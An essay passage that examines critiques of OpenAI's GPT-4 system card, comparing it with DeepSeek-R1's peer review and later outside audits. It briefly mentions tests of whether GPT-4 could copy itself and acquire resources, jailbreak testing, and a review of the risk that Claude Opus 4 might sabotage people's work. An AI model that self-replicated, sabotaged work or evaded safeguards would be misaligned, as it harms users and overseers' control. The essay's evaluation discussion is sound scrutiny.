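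In a footnote to the system card, OpenAI refers readers to two other documents for its categories of content and its justifications. It also wrote that it wanted default behaviour to reflect the values of a wide range of users, with public input on the limits. None of this explains why the report treats a request for cheap cigarettes as one the model should fulfil. There is a decent case for fulfilling it, since tobacco is legal and adults can make their own choices. But a clinic that helps people stop smoking would probably prefer the refusal that an earlier version of GPT-4 gave, and it needs to know the principle behind the change to predict what GPT-4 will tell its patients about alcohol or diet pills.

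OpenAI had largely made the complaint about Western testers itself. It disclosed that the experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries and tended to have advanced education or industry experience, and said this had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and probed the model's values. The reviewers acknowledge this disclosure and ask for broader perspectives in future versions. The number of experts doesn't resolve their concern, because fifty people with similar backgrounds may overlook the same problem. The safety scores don't resolve it either, since OpenAI chose what to measure partly based on what the experts had found.

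The outside experts also tested early versions of GPT-4 and precursors of the launch model. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It found the model ineffective at this but did not have access to the released version, which had improved in some relevant ways. OpenAI did its own adversarial testing of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release.

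Gallifant's group complain about missing prompts and responses when discussing medical tests of GPT-4, but the complaint applies equally to the safety results. OpenAI described the examples in its system card as "cherry picked" to illustrate particular risks, so readers can't use them to estimate how often GPT-4 fails. The toxicity result is easier to check than the others because it uses RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset. For the internal tests, outsiders have only the scores and a few examples.

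OpenAI had reasons not to publish its full set of test questions. The set would include working requests for dangerous information, and future models might train on the questions. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues withheld their own full set of drug questions to keep them out of training data. But OpenAI could have released the harmless questions, such as ordinary medical ones that the model should answer, and let independent auditors see the rest in confidence.

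Such access would also help when a company revises its results. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that in September 2026 OpenAI raised some of Astra's published evaluation scores after launch and kept changing others. An auditor who had the prompts and responses could work out whether the model, the test or the marking had changed.

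## Why the authors wanted outside scrutiny

Gallifant and colleagues argue that people outside the company, from many disciplines, must also review models like GPT-4, because more testing by OpenAI alone would not solve these problems. A company can choose which results of its own audit to share, and it has commercial reasons to hold some back. Even a diligent company will miss some of its model's biases, because they are too complex for any one group to find.

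A company that can choose which results to publish doesn't necessarily abuse that freedom. Nearly all of the evidence from Gallifant's group concerns information that OpenAI openly withheld, such as details of its training data, and readers can allow for a gap they know about. It would be worse if OpenAI had left out a test because it disliked the result, since readers wouldn't know that anything was missing.

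OpenAI's conflict of interest is hard to dispute, since the company gave competition as a reason for secrecy. The group doubt that one organisation can evaluate its own model to the standard of an independent regulator, or that a company under competitive pressure would resist using data that improved its model but fell into a grey area of privacy. But OpenAI also has a financial reason to be candid, because a hospital that discovers an undisclosed flaw may stop buying, and it did publish some of GPT-4's ugliest answers. The conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to check the results, without being evidence that they are false.

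The claim that no single group can find every bias is the most persuasive part of the argument, because it holds even if the company is honest. For example, Zack and colleagues devised a test of diagnoses by race and gender, and OpenAI's report includes nothing like it. But the claim applies equally to twelve reviewers reading a document, so it supports letting many people test the model more than it supports any particular panel. The reviewers do suggest open science and citizen science, in which members of the public take part in research.

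Their example of tools for detecting AI-written text is weaker. They suggest that these tools perform dismally partly because the makers can't see the models' code and training data. But lack of access was probably not the main problem, since OpenAI's own detector caught only 26% of AI-written text in the company's tests. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023.

### The "Toxic Content" claim

The group's only evidence that OpenAI quietly removed unfavourable material is an unreferenced claim about cuts to early drafts. The claim concerns files in LaTeX, a typesetting system many scientists use to write papers. Authors can leave notes and abandoned passages in a LaTeX file that don't appear in the PDF, and the preprint server lets readers download the LaTeX files of papers submitted that way.

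The claim is probably a misattribution. On 23 March 2023, the day after the group downloaded OpenAI's report, a widely read Twitter thread described cuts of this kind in a different paper about GPT-4, Microsoft's *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Microsoft's researchers had tested an early version of the model, and their LaTeX files still contained material on toxic output that they had cut from the PDF. No comparable finding about OpenAI's files is known. The group's wording is also a poor match for OpenAI's report, since the system card has a section on "harmful content" and none of its twelve risk headings mentions toxicity.

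OpenAI posted its report on the same server and revised it several times, so the group may have looked at a source file that nobody else wrote about. If so, they could have settled the matter by quoting a line from it.

Without this claim, the group have no example of OpenAI suppressing a result. Even if Microsoft made the cuts, they would show only that a major investor in OpenAI shortened a draft. The group can still say that self-audit makes selective reporting possible. That is enough to justify outside checks, just as companies with honest accountants still need auditors, but not enough to accuse OpenAI of hiding what it found. The unsupported sentence also got through PLOS Digital Health's peer review, so a journal's scrutiny evidently has limits too.

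### Accountability, liability and versions

The group ends with nine recommendations, most of them one line long. One is to "establish processes for review of industry research". The group doesn't say who would run the reviews, whether they would happen before a model's release, or what would happen if a company refused to take part.

For accountability, the reviewers want OpenAI to set out, at a minimum, the precautions it has taken, the precautions users should take, and the direct and indirect risks in different settings, with warnings against particular uses. OpenAI's system card already did some of this, but it organised the risks by type, such as privacy or cybersecurity. A hospital would need them organised by task so it could see, for instance, what might go wrong when GPT-4 summarises a patient's notes.

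Gallifant and colleagues concede that a disclaimer may be all the law requires of OpenAI. They think OpenAI ethically owes users more because it expects them to rely on GPT-4's answers. One approach they describe assigns responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Suppose GPT-4 leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary and a doctor then prescribes penicillin. OpenAI could have made such omissions rarer, the software company could have displayed the original notes beside the summary, and the hospital could have told its doctors to check them. Each might be partly to blame, but a patient who sued would struggle to prove whose failure caused the injury.

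The group therefore took an interest in the proposed EU AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume in some cases that a fault in an AI system had caused the harm. They doubted that it would cover GPT-4 but thought it might signal a change in how courts treat such cases. The European Commission dropped the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive keeps part of the idea. It counts software as a product and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it won't cover the model that the group reviewed.

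Gallifant and his colleagues also complain that GPT-4 had no version numbers and that OpenAI changed it without public documentation, which makes it hard to audit or for a regulator to certify. This is only partly right, because at launch OpenAI let developers fix their software to a dated version, gpt-4-0314. But it initially promised to support that version for only three months, and a hospital could hardly have validated a clinical tool in that time. People who used GPT-4 through ChatGPT couldn't fix the version at all.

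The group also recommends monitoring models after release, as regulators already do with drugs and medical devices. Version records matter for this monitoring. If a hospital finds that summaries omit more allergies in June than in May, it needs to know whether the model or its patients changed.

### What journal review did for DeepSeek-R1

Google had already put a language model through journal review when the group's article appeared. Nature published Google's paper on the model, Med-PaLM, in July 2023. The group praise that paper's openness but cite it as a preprint. They therefore miss the best precedent for what they recommend, although Med-PaLM was a specialist medical model.

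A better comparison with GPT-4 is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that is especially good at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek released it with a preprint in January 2025. Eight referees then examined the paper, and Nature published it in September as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Nature also published the referees' exchanges with the company. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* calls R1 the first major language model thought to have gone through peer review.

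In response to the referees, DeepSeek added details about its training data and the model's safety, and described R1 in less human terms. The published paper has a long supplement covering two subjects on which Gallifant's group wanted more information from OpenAI.

To limit contamination, DeepSeek removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts. Like OpenAI, the company admitted that its search could not catch paraphrases, and it warned that scores on tests released before 2024 might be inflated. It also tested R1 on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which was held after the model's release. R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 79.8% on the 2024 exam. The two exams may differ in difficulty, but a model that had mostly memorised its answers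 would probably have done much worse on the new one. Readers can draw that conclusion without seeing the training data, which they could not do from OpenAI's search for matching strings.

The other is safety. DeepSeek tested R1 on six public benchmarks and its own set of questions, in many languages and against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Without an added filter, it rated R1's safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The results improved when DeepSeek added the filter from its own service, which uses a second model to review conversations containing suspicious keywords. People who download R1 don't get this filter automatically, so DeepSeek advises developers to build something similar. This advice is close to the statement of precautions for users that Gallifant's group had asked OpenAI to provide.

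DeepSeek designed and ran all of these safety tests itself. Journal review can therefore improve a self-audit, but the company still does the auditing.

The referees did not get DeepSeek to publish its training data either. Guo and colleagues released only samples of the data used in later training, and described the underlying model's sources as web pages and e-books. The missing data mattered because people at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, though the web pages in its data included some AI-generated text. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but he found the denial plausible, mainly because other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggested that DeepSeek's method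 was good enough without such copying.

Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, continued to disagree with DeepSeek about what R1 was doing. The published paper still describes an "aha moment" in which the model appears to rethink a problem. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Kambhampati objects that when R1's final answer was correct, DeepSeek rewarded the whole response, including any dead ends, so the written steps needn't show how the model reached its answer.

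A researcher in AI governance later criticised DeepSeek's paper in the journal Discover Artificial Intelligence and explained why in a blog post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The supplement gives the number of mathematics problems and the amount of code used in training, but the critic found too little about where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, and whether it raised problems of bias or copyright. The critic also objected that fixed safety tests can't anticipate what malicious users will try, and that the paper never discusses who is responsible for harmful output. The complaints about data and responsibility are nearly the same as those Gallifant's group made about GPT-4, and review by eight referees had not resolved them, even with a willing company.

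### Secrecy, delay and access

DeepSeek went through review at a leading journal and still kept most of its data private, which suggests that OpenAI could undergo outside review without exposing its trade secrets. But withholding the data limited what DeepSeek's referees could establish.

A more serious objection is that these reviews come too late to protect a model's first users, though they can still correct the record. Gallifant's group published their review ten months after GPT-4's release, by which time OpenAI had announced a successor, GPT-4 Turbo. Professional journals were not much faster with the other two models. Med-PaLM took about seven months to go from preprint to publication and R1 took nearly eight, and by then people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times.

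Reviewers would have to start before release to do that. OpenAI had time, because its outside specialists began testing GPT-4 about seven months before the launch. It could have given a second group a draft of the report and permission to publish their comments on launch day. Journals don't normally work like this, so the company or a regulator would have to arrange it.

The reviewers' lack of access also matters, more than whether a journal is involved. Anyone can download R1 and test it, and Tunstall relied on other laboratories' replications as well as DeepSeek's answers, so some of the confidence in the R1 paper came from the model's openness. The group reviewing GPT-4 had no comparable openness to rely on, although they could have done more with the access available in 2023, when Zack and colleagues sent the model thousands of queries.

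### What became of the proposals

Gallifant later led the development of TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline published in Nature Medicine in January 2025. It is a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems for studies that develop or evaluate language models in healthcare, though some items apply only to certain kinds of study. A journal can reject a paper that doesn't follow it. But no journal can enforce it on a company that posts a report on its own website, so the guideline would not have bound OpenAI in 2023 and would not bind it now.

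Some companies have invited outsiders to review their accounts of risk. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the danger that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but had reservations about parts of the argument. In 2026, Anthropic began requiring outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances. This kind of review is much closer to peer review than anything OpenAI arranged for the GPT-4 report, because the reviewers could question the company and publish their disagreements. But it is much narrower than what Gallifant's group wanted. The company chooses the reviewers, who are specialists in AI safety, and a hospital can't learn from a review of sabotage whether a model underestimates women's pain.

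Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Gallifant's group had none of these powers. But the Commission must keep trade secrets confidential, so a hospital may never learn what the experts found.

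Companies still publish most of their reports without any outside check. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports, published since 2020, on models that anyone can download. Only 8 included a third-party evaluation. Only one, for OLMoE, gave the mixture and amount of training data and the computing power used. The reports claimed 73 innovations in model design or training. For 19 of these, the developers had compared the model with and without the new feature while keeping its size and data the same. For 34, they offered no comparison.

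These figures probably make the field look better than it is, because Türkoğlu could sample only models with a linked paper, which excluded 80 of the 171 model designs in the source software library. AI models did the coding, and although a script confirmed that their quotations were real, no human checked their judgements. The two main coders often disagreed about whether a report described its data mixture well enough for others to rebuild it, so that result is especially uncertain.

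Türkoğlu proposes that developers who can't disclose something should at least say what they are withholding. OpenAI did this in one sentence of the GPT-4 report, and that sentence made the report notorious.
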